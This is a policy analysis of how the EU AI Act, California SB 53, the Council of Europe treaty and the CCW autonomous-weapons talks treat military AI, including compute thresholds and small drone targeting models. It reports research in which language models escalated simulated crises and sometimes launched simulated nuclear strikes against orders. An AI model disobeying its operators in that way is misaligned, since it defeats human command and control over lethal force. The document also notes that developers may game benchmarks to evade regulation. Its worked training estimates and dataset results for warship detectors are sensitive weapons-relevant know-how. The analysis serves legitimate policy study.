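Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. A company that sells the same product to soldiers and hospitals still has to follow the Act, because the product's purpose is not exclusively military.

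The text of SB 53 in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risks, but does not exempt the armed forces as such. Legislators added this exclusion by amendment, along with one for information that is already public, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A developer must still publish a safety framework and report incidents, but when it assesses catastrophic risks, it can ignore the chance that a lawful American air strike planned with its model will kill more than 50 people.

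The exemption covers only lawful operations of the federal government, so foreign armies and state police forces do not qualify. Someone would have to establish that a federal operation was unlawful to show that it falls outside the exemption. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so the Pentagon could in principle negotiate contracts that override some of the duties.

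The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Its Framework Convention requires governments to ensure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 excludes national defence completely. Governments may also exempt activities that protect national security, such as an intelligence agency's use of AI, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions.

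Bruun and colleagues report that the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, terms for its scientific panel and global dialogue that leave out military AI. A December 2025 resolution on military AI, which set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, did go to a vote. 167 states supported it, and the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi opposed it. Some of those five governments might also have resisted the panel's mandate if it had included weapons.

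### Reasons for leaving armies out

The EU's main legal reason for leaving out the military is Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. California is also limited, because the US Constitution prevents states from directly regulating federal operations. Congress, however, can make rules for the armed forces, so the same exclusion in the FRONTIER Act is a political choice.

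One practical reason to leave out the military is secrecy. Companies that follow the AI Act share documents with regulators and customers, and armed forces might not want a civilian office in Brussels to know which sensors a targeting system relies on. But the American laws, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, already address some of this by letting companies remove details from published documents to protect national security. A government could also appoint inspectors with security clearance. So although secrecy is a good reason not to publish everything, it is a weak reason to rule out all inspection.

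A third reason, given in the preamble to the AI Act, is that international law is a more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. This is partly convincing, because product safety law is meant to prevent harm to people, which many weapons are designed to cause. International humanitarian law at least distinguishes between lawful and unlawful harm. But it mainly governs how people fight, so it does not require developers to document training data or report near misses. States that have joined the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review whether new weapons are lawful, though they choose their own methods and need not publish the results.

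Armed forces also have their own technical rules. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify said that defence systems must meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory." Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX doubted that these were enough, because military AI keeps changing and would need continuous monitoring to meet civilian requirements.

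### When military technology comes home

Critics of the European exclusion worry most about products that move between armies and civilian life. The Act's preamble includes systems with both military and civilian purposes, so Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, went too far when he told Besliu that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems. But the preamble adds that including these systems must not stop an army from using them. A seller can therefore have duties towards its civilian customers while the military customer has none.

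The Act also applies when a military system is put to civilian use, and as Gambula explained, even brief use is enough. If an army trains software to spot suspicious movements at a checkpoint and a police force later borrows it to watch a demonstration, the police must comply with the Act, although law enforcement has some exemptions of its own.

Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argued that regulators who first see a military AI system when it enters the civilian market cannot fully examine how its developers collected data and trained the models. Some of the data may be classified, or may come from people who never consented. Developers may also have built the software to treat people as potential threats, and that design remains in civilian use. Ajanovic said that authorities routinely use terrorism-detection tools against street activists, and wants safeguards on the military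 systems themselves.

Militaries also use civilian products. Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, used Google Photos, a consumer product, alongside facial recognition software from the company Corsight to help identify potential targets. Rules for civilian AI can require Google to treat customers' data properly, but they do not govern how an intelligence unit uses the product.

European public money supports some of the technology that worries these critics. The European Defence Fund has funded FaRADAI, an €18 million project on military AI that involves the German company Hensoldt, and EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project on automated cyber defence led by Spain's Indra. Both companies make dual-use products. Besliu found that no EU institution has authority to track these systems after the projects end. In the United States, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office oversees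 AI from development to deployment.

There is still little evidence that the exclusion has caused harm in Europe. Besliu's examples of misuse mostly concern facial recognition and surveillance, and Hensoldt says that nobody has deployed its mission computers or military sensors for civilian purposes. The critics have a stronger case about timing. If an army expects to pass software on to the police, it could keep records of the training data from the start without making them public. Reconstructing those records years later would be much harder.

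### The drone, the protein tool and the target list

The quadcopter with a small target-recognition model is the simplest case. If armies are its only customers, Article 2(3) excludes the system from the AI Act. If the maker also sells it to police, the Act applies, and the duties depend on what the software does. Recognising faces in public could fall under some of the strictest rules, while finding stolen trucks might bring hardly any duties. SB 53 does not apply to either version because the model was trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP.

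Both laws probably don't cover the protein design tool, for reasons unrelated to the military. The AI Act exempts models that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research. A company selling the tool commercially could not use this exemption, but its model might still not count as general-purpose. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, general-purpose models are mainly those that generate language, images or video, and this one generates protein sequences. SB 53 applies only to models with broad training data, many possible uses and more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, which would rule out most such tools.

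An AI agent that operates the protein tool could be a frontier model, and its developer would then have duties under both laws. SB 53 excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". That exception might cover an agent that merely passed on a scientist's instructions, but probably not one that chose the target protein, corrected failed designs and ordered the DNA for an untrained user.

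The maker of a general-purpose model most clearly keeps its duties in the case of the military planning system. Its duties under the AI Act apply once it has placed the model on the European market, and they still apply if it also sells the model to an army. The army has no duties under the Act, and neither does a contractor that turns the model into a purely military system. Fine-tuning the model does not usually make a contractor responsible for it either. Under the Commission's guidelines, the contractor becomes responsible only if the fine-tuning uses more than about a third of the original training compute.

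The Act is less clear about a frontier model that a company trains for one defence ministry and never offers to anyone else, because Article 2(3) mentions AI systems but not models. The company could argue that it has not placed the model on the market and that national security is the member state's responsibility, and it would probably win.

Even a company that meets its duties has little reason to examine the target list. It has to test for the risks in the code of practice, which do not include mistaking a school for a barracks. If such a mistake led officers to approve a strike on a school, the company probably would not have to report it, because the error happened in an excluded system, and it might never hear about it. The company could try to set limits in its contract with the army, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, but neither law requires this.

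Under SB 53, the company would still publish its framework and report critical incidents, except where this conflicts with a federal contract. If the customer is the US military, lawful strikes do not count as catastrophic risks. If the customer is a foreign army, the exemption for federal activity does not apply, but the company could argue that the officers who approve each target provide meaningful human oversight. An opponent could reply that officers who approve a target every few seconds do not provide meaningful oversight. The opponent would also have to show that the model's conduct would be murder or another listed crime if a person had done it, but soldiers may generally kill enemy combatants in war.

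## Do limits on training compute catch targeting systems?

Compute thresholds apply to some of the frontier models that armies use for planning, but almost never to the software that steers a drone or missile to its target. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) attributes this gap to a mistaken belief among American officials that the danger of an AI system depends mainly on how much computing went into it.

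### How compute became the measure

Their argument starts with the discovery that language models improve fairly predictably as developers increase the number of parameters, the training data and the compute together. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. Compute was the easiest of the three to express as a single number. In 2020 the security scholar Ben Buchanan argued that compute also gave the United States a durable advantage, because few companies make advanced chips and officials can control chip exports.

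Counting compute suited the agencies that had to write the rules, because export officials already worked with numerical limits, licences and inspections of goods. It is much harder for them to find out what a user intends to do with a model, or how an army will use it in operations.

Gupta and Reddie say that compute was a bottleneck for frontier research, and that policymakers then began, without justification, to treat it as a measure of how easily someone could turn AI into a weapon. President Biden justified a 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, by pointing to cyberattacks and to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. But the order's main reporting duties began at 10^26 training operations, whether or not a model could help with such attacks or weapons.

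None of these rules defined "weaponisation". Gupta and Reddie think this made the rules easy to abandon, since nobody had to show that a looser rule would be safe. Their example is a January 2025 rule on the spread of AI chips and models. Within four months the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. However, a new administration had taken office in between, and it might have dropped even a precisely worded rule. The evidence is better for their other claim, that limits on compute miss many of the systems most useful as weapons.

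### Small models in drones

Gupta and Reddie's first example is Ukraine, whose forces use models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth as many as the smallest language models. The models run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a computer module small enough to fit in a drone and roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as the company's H200 data-centre chip.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and manufacturers for its March 2025 study *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The study found that Ukrainian companies were training small models on small datasets, so that the models could run on cheap chips and engineers could retrain them quickly. Drones that could navigate by themselves hit their targets about 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 10 to 20% for those that could not. One or two drones could often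 do a job that had taken eight or nine.

These drones were mostly not autonomous weapons. CSIS found that people still decided what to attack, and that the technology was not yet good enough for full autonomy. So the study shows that a small model can make a weapon much more effective, but not that such a model can choose targets well.

In a more recent case, a Russian Molniya drone apparently chose its own target. It exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a New York Times report on the attack. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reports that investigators found a Jetson Orin module in the wreckage, with unencrypted object-recognition code that was still readable. The account relies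 on officials from one side of the war, though also on specialists who examined the drone. In August, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026) reported the same kind of module in a new cruise missile. This is weaker evidence, because the module alone does not show what the missile's software did.

Gupta and Reddie's second example is a dataset called Zhousidun ("Zeus's Shield"), the Chinese nickname for the Aegis combat system on American warships. Berkeley researchers found it in August 2023 on Roboflow, a public website for sharing training images. It has 608 pictures, mostly of American destroyers, with boxes drawn around the ships' radars and missile launchers.

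*The LLM Mirage* describes Zhousidun as a dataset for training a model to target these components. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, were less sure of this when they first analysed it. They thought its creator could have been a naval computer scientist, a university researcher or an undergraduate hoping to impress defence companies. This uncertainty supports the argument about compute, because a rule aimed at giant data centres would affect none of the three. A Chinese military research team has since openly published a larger collection of more than 2,000 pairs of visible-light and infrared pictures of ships, according to The Star's *China opens world's largest ship data set* (2026).

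### A detector's training run

The following illustrative calculation does not describe a real weapon. Suppose an engineer trains a detector, a model that finds and labels objects in pictures, and it needs 10^10 FLOP to process one image. This figure is realistic. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) mentions an accurate image classifier that needs 10.2 billion operations per image and a less accurate one, from less than a year earlier, that needed 17.6 billion.

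Training takes about three times as many operations per image as simply running the model. The engineer has 100,000 images and shows each of them to the model 100 times:

10^10 FLOP × 3 × 100,000 images × 100 showings = 3 × 10^17 FLOP

The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 33 million times the compute needed to train the detector. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, can perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. The chip would finish training the detector in about 16 minutes but would need roughly a thousand years to reach the threshold. The paper also estimates that renting enough computing for 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million. At the same price, training the detector would cost about 20 cents.

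An engineer would often start from a model already trained on everyday photographs. Even if that earlier training took a thousand times as much compute as the illustration, the threshold would be more than 30,000 times the total. Real projects can also be smaller. Gupta and colleagues trained a detector on Zhousidun by showing it each of 557 images 200 times, for a total of about 111,000 showings, compared with ten million in the illustration.

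Lawmakers could lower the threshold to 10^17 FLOP, but it would then apply to students' coursework and to software that looks for tumours or diseased crops. Heim and Koessler, writing with biology in mind, suggest two tests for a compute threshold in a specialised field. Compute should be strongly related to risk, and the number of developers above the threshold should be small enough to supervise. A threshold for detectors would fail the second test.

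It might fail the first as well. In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta and colleagues compare two models on image segmentation, which is marking the exact area an object occupies in a picture and can be used by armies for targeting. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 out of 100, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. But the two models have different designs, so the comparison does not show whether a larger version of UniLSeg would score higher.

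A lower compute threshold would not bring detectors under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. As *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains, these rules cover only models that show "significant generality". A model that only recognises warships does not qualify, however much compute its developer uses.

A compute threshold can also cover a model that is of no use in an attack. Suppose a developer trains a language model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and sells it for translating and summarising insurance documents, and thorough testing finds that it gives no useful help to someone planning an attack. The developer still has to notify the Commission, and may have to take on the extra duties, because the model is above the European threshold. Nobody has to notify the Commission about the 20-cent detector, even if it can guide an explosive drone into a lorry.

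### A filter for general-purpose models

People who defend compute thresholds accept most of this. Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk". More compute usually means a model predicts its data with fewer errors, fewer errors usually mean greater abilities, and greater abilities usually mean greater risk. Each of these relationships is inexact, so the connection between compute and risk is even looser.

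They support thresholds anyway, as an "initial filter". Companies know their training compute in advance, and the owner of the data centre can help check the figure without seeing the model's design. Tests of what a model can do are a better guide to risk, but nobody can run them on a model that does not exist yet. So a regulator could use compute to decide which models to examine, and the tests to decide what precautions their developers must take. The EU already does something similar by giving extra duties to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, although having many users does not make a platform harmful. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also describes compute as a first filter, and gives separate roles to limits on capability and limits on risk.

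Heim and Koessler intend this filter only for general-purpose models, and say that most AI rules should not depend on compute at all. By their standard, the filter does not fail if it misses a missile's seeker, the part that finds and follows the target. Gupta and Reddie do not say that compute is irrelevant either. Their criticism is strongest where a number alone decides the outcome, as when chip performance determines whether a company needs an export licence, and weaker where the number only triggers an investigation.

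But this defence of compute limits depends on other rules covering dangerous small models. General AI laws mostly do not regulate armies, so the rules covering a drone's detector would have to be weapons rules.

Limits on training compute also miss some general-purpose models. *Small models, big threats* (2026) warns that developers are compressing advanced abilities into language models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which people can run on cheap hardware. These models are still far larger than the detectors in Ukrainian drones. Developers can also use more compute when a model answers a question instead of when they train it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might then need only 10^24, because the model can reason for longer or make many attempts. None of the thresholds the paper examines counts this later compute,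 but the paper still recommends them for choosing which models to review more closely.

Compute thresholds work better for military planning. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that defence contractors have partnered with leading AI companies to build military applications on frontier models. Estimates collected in *Data-Centric AI Governance* put GPT-4 at 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP and Gemini 1.5 at 5 × 10^25, both above the European threshold, and the largest later models have used much more. Llama-3-70B, which a contractor can download and adapt, is slightly below the threshold at 6.3 × 10^24. A threshold is therefore likely to apply to the best planning models, although the tests it triggers may be unrelated to choosing targets.

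### Compute limits for armies alone

Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, suggest limiting compute for military systems only. This would avoid holding back civilian research and give negotiators a quantity they might be able to check. The idea relies on the hypothesis that compute tracks particular risks more closely in military systems than in AI generally. They call for research on this in autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning.

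For autonomous weapons, the evidence so far is mostly against the hypothesis, because small detectors are already useful in war. The evidence on planning is unclear. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, although Claude 2's training compute, estimated at 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, is below the European threshold. Xu and colleagues later found that better reasoning did not stop newer models from making catastrophic choices, and that models sometimes launched simulated nuclear strikes against orders. The companies had trained these models in different ways, so neither experiment can isolate the effect of compute.

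A better test would use several versions of the same detector. Researchers could train them on identical pictures with increasing compute, say from 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP, then try them in unfamiliar terrain, in smoke and among decoys. They would count how many targets each version missed and how many civilian vehicles it mistook for military ones. Then they would keep compute constant and improve the pictures. The results would support the hypothesis if compute accounted for most of the improvement, and helped more than it does in a similar civilian task such as spotting diseased crops. They would weaken it if performance stopped improving at a level of compute that any laptop can supply. To test planning, researchers could run small and large models from one family through the same simulated crises and record how often each escalated or disobeyed.

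Anyone proposing a limit on training compute would have to say which risk it is meant to reduce, because more compute could raise one risk and lower another. Heim and Koessler point out that a more capable model is more dangerous if misused, but may also be more accurate and harder to trick, and that nobody has the data to say which effect is larger. A strict limit might leave an army with just as many autonomous weapons but worse recognition software.

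Even if the hypothesis is right, negotiators would have to decide whether an army that adapts a commercial model must count the compute used in the model's original training. Fine-tuning usually takes only about 1% as much compute, so an army that counted only its own fine-tuning could stay below almost any limit. If it also had to count the original training, a low limit would amount to a ban on frontier models in the armed forces. Governments that are already buying these models would probably refuse.

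### Measuring what a system can do

Gupta and Reddie would start by defining the harm. Under their definition, an AI system is weaponised if someone intentionally uses it to cause harm, or if it has an "objective immediate capability" to do so, whatever its developer intended. The harm can be physical, digital or psychological. The definition also covers creating an asymmetric advantage in a conflict, such as letting a small force defeat a much larger one, and giving material help with any of these. It doesn't depend on the amount of compute, so a drone's detector could qualify while a very large office assistant might not.

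This definition is so broad that it could cover software for planning supply routes. Gupta and Reddie narrow it by excluding systems that would need major changes first, such as a crop-monitoring model that could identify military targets only after substantial retraining. But as the illustration showed, the computing for such retraining may cost less than a dollar. Most of the effort would go into collecting and labelling pictures of the targets, so whether a system is excluded would depend largely on who has those pictures.

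They propose measuring capability with benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed data, scoring, conditions and hardware. One might test whether a model can write working attacks on deliberately flawed software. Another might score how well a model recognises objects in overhead images as the camera's signal gets worse.

The benchmarks would be "live", meaning testing would continue as the technology changed. Chip makers that wanted export licences would provide new hardware for testing, and companies with large private datasets would provide samples. Outside researchers would use both to build the best systems they could. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would design the tests, and a secure national computing facility would host them. If the tests showed that mid-range chips were enough for a dangerous task, the Commerce Department would have to update its thresholds.

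The Zhousidun study shows that a benchmark score can be misleading. Gupta and colleagues trained their detector on 557 of the pictures and tested it on the other 51. It scored 0.926 out of 1, which they say many people who work on targeting would consider quite good. The score fell to 0.45 on computer-generated pictures of a destroyer at sea. The detector found 26% of the radars and launchers in those pictures, although 87% of its detections were correct. When the pictures imitated a satellite's view, it found 18%. They concluded that no military was likely to use such a model. A regulator who saw only the first score would have overestimated the danger. Regulators could also underestimate the danger if their test pictures were worse than an army's own.

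Benchmarks also depend on cooperation. Heim and Koessler warn that a developer might adjust its model's score on a benchmark to escape regulation without making the model much less capable. A foreign army would not submit its missile software for testing. Gupta and Reddie's plan partly avoids this problem, because outside researchers would find out what anyone could build with the same chips and data. But those researchers would be trying to make systems as good as possible at dangerous tasks, and their methods could leak. Gupta and Reddie worry that developers will train models to pass the tests, and that those with privileged access to testing will gain an advantage.

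Someone would still have to turn the results into a rule. If live tests confirmed that a Jetson module was enough to find a tank, the Commerce Department would have to consider restricting hardware that also runs factory robots and delivery machines. Such a restriction would be far too broad, for much the same reason that a training threshold of 10^17 FLOP would be.

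## What would a treaty on autonomous weapons prohibit?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Most proposals for one take a two-tier approach, banning some of these weapons outright and restricting how armies use the rest. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, the group of governmental experts of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed on a set of "elements" for such an instrument. In November the convention's member states asked the group to draft the instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

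An outright ban suits weapons that would be unlawful whatever orders a commander gave, such as those so erratic that nobody could predict what they would hit. A loitering munition that searches for radar trucks might be lawful to use in an empty desert but unlawful beside a busy road, so a rule for it has to cover where, when and against what an army uses it.

Governments disagree mostly about how much to ban. One camp would ban only what humanitarian law already forbids, while the other would also ban weapons that an army might occasionally be able to use lawfully, such as those that target people. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the group's final week, Switzerland said it would judge the text partly by whether it kept both tiers.

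### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report defines an autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon and other technology "operating together". The system must be able to identify, select and engage a target, and kill someone by doing so, without a human operator intervening.

A sub-paragraph separates these systems from guided weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put his understanding of the text on record before the group adopted it. He distinguished a specific group of targets, chosen by the people planning the attack, from a category of targets within which the weapon selects what to attack. Only a weapon that works from a category is certain to fall under the definition. For example, if a commander points to five radar trucks parked in a field and fires five missiles that divide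 the trucks among themselves, those missiles are probably not autonomous weapons. The same missiles would be autonomous weapons if the commander sent them to find any radar trucks in the valley.

Delegations argued for years over the word "lethal", and Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, describes one round of the dispute. On a narrow reading, a lethal weapon is one designed to kill people. This would exclude the radar hunter, whose target is a machine, along with guns that shoot down missiles and anything meant to injure or disable. In den Bosch rejected this reading. He said the group had considered definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. The definition depends on what the system can do, so it covers the radar hunter, whose explosion can kill the truck's crew. It would still exclude autonomous jammers and drones that catch other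 drones in a net.

The word "identify" causes a different problem. A landmine reacts to weight or movement without working out what caused it, so a definition that requires identification probably excludes mines, and perhaps also a gun that fires at any moving source of heat. The ICRC's definition doesn't require identification, so it covers both. Many governments are content to leave mines to the treaties that already deal with them, but a state could also use the word to exclude more advanced weapons. It could argue that a commander who loads a particular radar's radio signature into a loitering munition has already identified the target, and that the munition only selects and engages it. In den Bosch's statement makes that argument harder to make, because a weapon that chooses objects within a category still meets the definition.

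The wording of the definition changed repeatedly. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reports that changes the chair presented to observers in January restored "identify" and replaced "death" with "loss of life". In a working paper on what it means for a machine to select a target, the legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) discusses "identify", the third verb in the definition, and compares the chair's wording with the US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons and another definition that mentions only selecting and engaging. A third verb makes it easier for a government to keep a particular weapon out of a treaty, because the government only has to show that a person performs one of the three actions.

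Because the definition depends on capability, it could be much broader than it first appears. On the chair's reading, it seems to cover the quadcopter that can either ask an operator to confirm each attack or attack by itself, even while an operator is confirming every attack. This would help inspectors, who could look at what the drone can do without finding out which mode it was in.

Sari raises a harder case in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Earlier drafts, including the GGE on LAWS text of December 2025, required the parts of a system to be "functionally integrated". A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The adopted words, "operating together", are looser. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a truck, a computer elsewhere may classify it, and the closest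 launcher may fire, and an hour later the combination could be different. If every part that can contribute counts as part of the weapon, states party to the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions might have to give a radar or a data-processing program the legal review they give to new weapons. In den Bosch said the new words meant the same as the old ones. Sari doubts this, and he seems right that the next round of negotiations will have to settle it.

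### What the elements forbid and restrict

The main prohibition in the July draft bars armies from using an autonomous weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as humanitarian law requires. A commander does not have to know which truck a loitering munition will hit. According to a United Nations transcript of the September debate, one delegation insisted on keeping the word "anticipated" because the law requires a reasonable judgement in advance, not perfect prediction. But if the munition's software might mistake a school bus for a radar truck in fog, and nobody has tested it in fog, the commander cannot make that judgement on a foggy day.

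The draft supported this prohibition with duties that apply before a weapon is deployed. Armed forces would have to test the weapon and be able to rely on how it identifies, selects and engages targets. Several governments disliked the technical vocabulary. One said in a recorded UN session that words such as "predictable" and "explainable" have separate technical meanings, and that the important question is whether a system is predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. The same delegation wanted to restore the word "realistic" to the passage on testing. In den Bosch summarised the adopted version as requiring that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

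The elements also require control and human judgement over the weapons, and list measures for exercising both. In its 2023 report, the group had already told states to limit, when necessary, the types of target a system can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. In den Bosch said that part of the September draft followed the language of that report, with clarifications to make it workable. The supervision this requires is less clear. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the measures do not require constant direct control, and that a weapon may act autonomously within mission parameters a person has authorised, for example to navigate or protect itself.

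The US directive already requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for further input (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The directive leaves the area and the period to the commander, and so do the elements, as far as the negotiators have described them. Neither sets a fixed limit for every army, such as two hours or 400 square kilometres.

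The principle on accountability is that people remain responsible. According to a United Nations transcript, Peru welcomed the recognition that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines" and that the weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command. If a loitering munition destroys an ambulance, an officer cannot avoid responsibility by saying that the software chose the target. The text is less specific about which officer is responsible, or what should happen to a programmer whose mistake caused the strike. To avoid interfering in states' internal matters, In den Bosch cut one of the final paragraphs back to its essence.

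In den Bosch also removed a paragraph the day before adoption. Austria regretted the loss and said the paragraph dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Some governments would not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken duties states already have. He suggested leaving the matter to future negotiations. Without that paragraph, the elements are mainly about how armies use autonomous weapons, so a company could presumably build and stockpile a weapon that no army may lawfully fire.

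### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. It regards the elements as a good enough basis for negotiations, and as a sufficient answer on unpredictable weapons if the wording survives. But ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked for two additions, and the group's text has neither:

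- A ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people.
- A rule that armies may use autonomous weapons only against military objectives by nature, such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars.

The wording of the ban on targeting people comes almost directly from the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines. The ban depends on what triggers the weapon, not on who dies. An autonomous weapon that destroys a tank and kills the soldiers inside would remain legal, but one triggered by the same soldiers walking beside the tank would be banned.

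The ICRC doubts that such a weapon could be used in any realistic battle without a significant risk of unlawful killing. An army that sends out a machine unable to recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers may in effect be refusing to take prisoners, which is a war crime. The ICRC also expects the weapons to spread. Criminals or terrorists might acquire or modify them, and police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows the police to use lethal force only as a last resort.

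The rule on targets was in earlier drafts, including the one from December 2025, but was later dropped. It is meant for objects that, unlike a military radar, are military only some of the time. For example, soldiers may borrow a civilian bus in the morning and return it at noon. A weapon launched at eleven with the bus in its target profile could reach it at half past twelve, when it is full of commuters.

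| Weapon | Elements adopted in September | With the ICRC's two additions |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that hunts for military radars | Restricted | Restricted |
| The same munition, looking for lorries that soldiers have borrowed | Restricted | Forbidden |
| Sentry gun that fires at anyone who enters an area | Restricted, unless its effects are unforeseeable | Forbidden |
| Drone whose behaviour its users cannot foresee | Forbidden | Forbidden |
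| Planning software that proposes targets to an officer | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

The additions would rule out some weapons that armies have reason to want. An army defending a long border might want guns that fire at infantry without waiting for an operator, and supply lorries are often more valuable targets than tanks. A government could argue that the effects of a sentry gun in a fenced and marked minefield that civilians never enter are as easy to judge in advance as those of a weapon that hunts radars. This is the best argument for restricting anti-personnel weapons rather than banning them, but it holds only if the fence stays up and nobody inside tries to surrender. The ICRC's proposal would be easier to apply, because an investigator who recovered a drone whose target profile included people would not have to work out what its user had expected to happen.

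### How consensus shaped the outcome

The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a text. Support for negotiations still grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate from the chair's draft. A year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members among them, just over half of the membership.

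But a majority cannot force a decision in Geneva, and one determined government can take up a lot of time. In November 2025 a procedural dispute cut the convention's annual meeting to 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. In March 2026 Belgium warned the group against a "consensus spree" in which delegations kept deleting paragraphs until nobody objected, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the adopted report did not reflect all the progress governments had made, but was enough to start negotiating.

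The governments that joined the consensus also disagreed about the text's purpose. Türkiye said on the last day that the paragraphs worded with "must" only restate each state's existing obligations, and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. It ruled out any duty to share source code or training data. Other governments accepted the same text because they saw it as a step towards a binding instrument.

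At the convention's Seventh Review Conference, held from 16 to 21 November, members could not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. They gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The legal news service JURIST attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia.

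The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs the technology. Two months earlier, at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia had said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. But it wanted the expert group to continue as a forum for discussion.

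China's position is less clear. At the same meeting it supported developing rules within the convention and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. In a 2022 working paper it had proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but described these as systems that nobody can switch off, that kill indiscriminately and that keep learning beyond what people expect. Hardly any weapon fits that description, so China can support such a ban without giving up much.

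European states were divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland, together with Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, led the push for a binding protocol. Austria had argued that another mandate merely to deliberate would solve nothing. France had been willing to accept the September text while reminding colleagues that it was not a treaty, and the United Kingdom wanted a way forward that "can command broad support". Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

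Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces the government statement, which describes the group's new task as beginning to draft an instrument. The group's previous mandate was only to formulate elements. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. On 3 December, a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC, 2026), returned to the missing ban on targeting people.

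How much the compromise matters will depend on what happens in 2028. Diplomats can draft the same text without knowing its legal form, and some governments may accept stricter wording if they think it will be voluntary. But a government that helped write strict rules can still refuse, on its own, to make them binding at the end.

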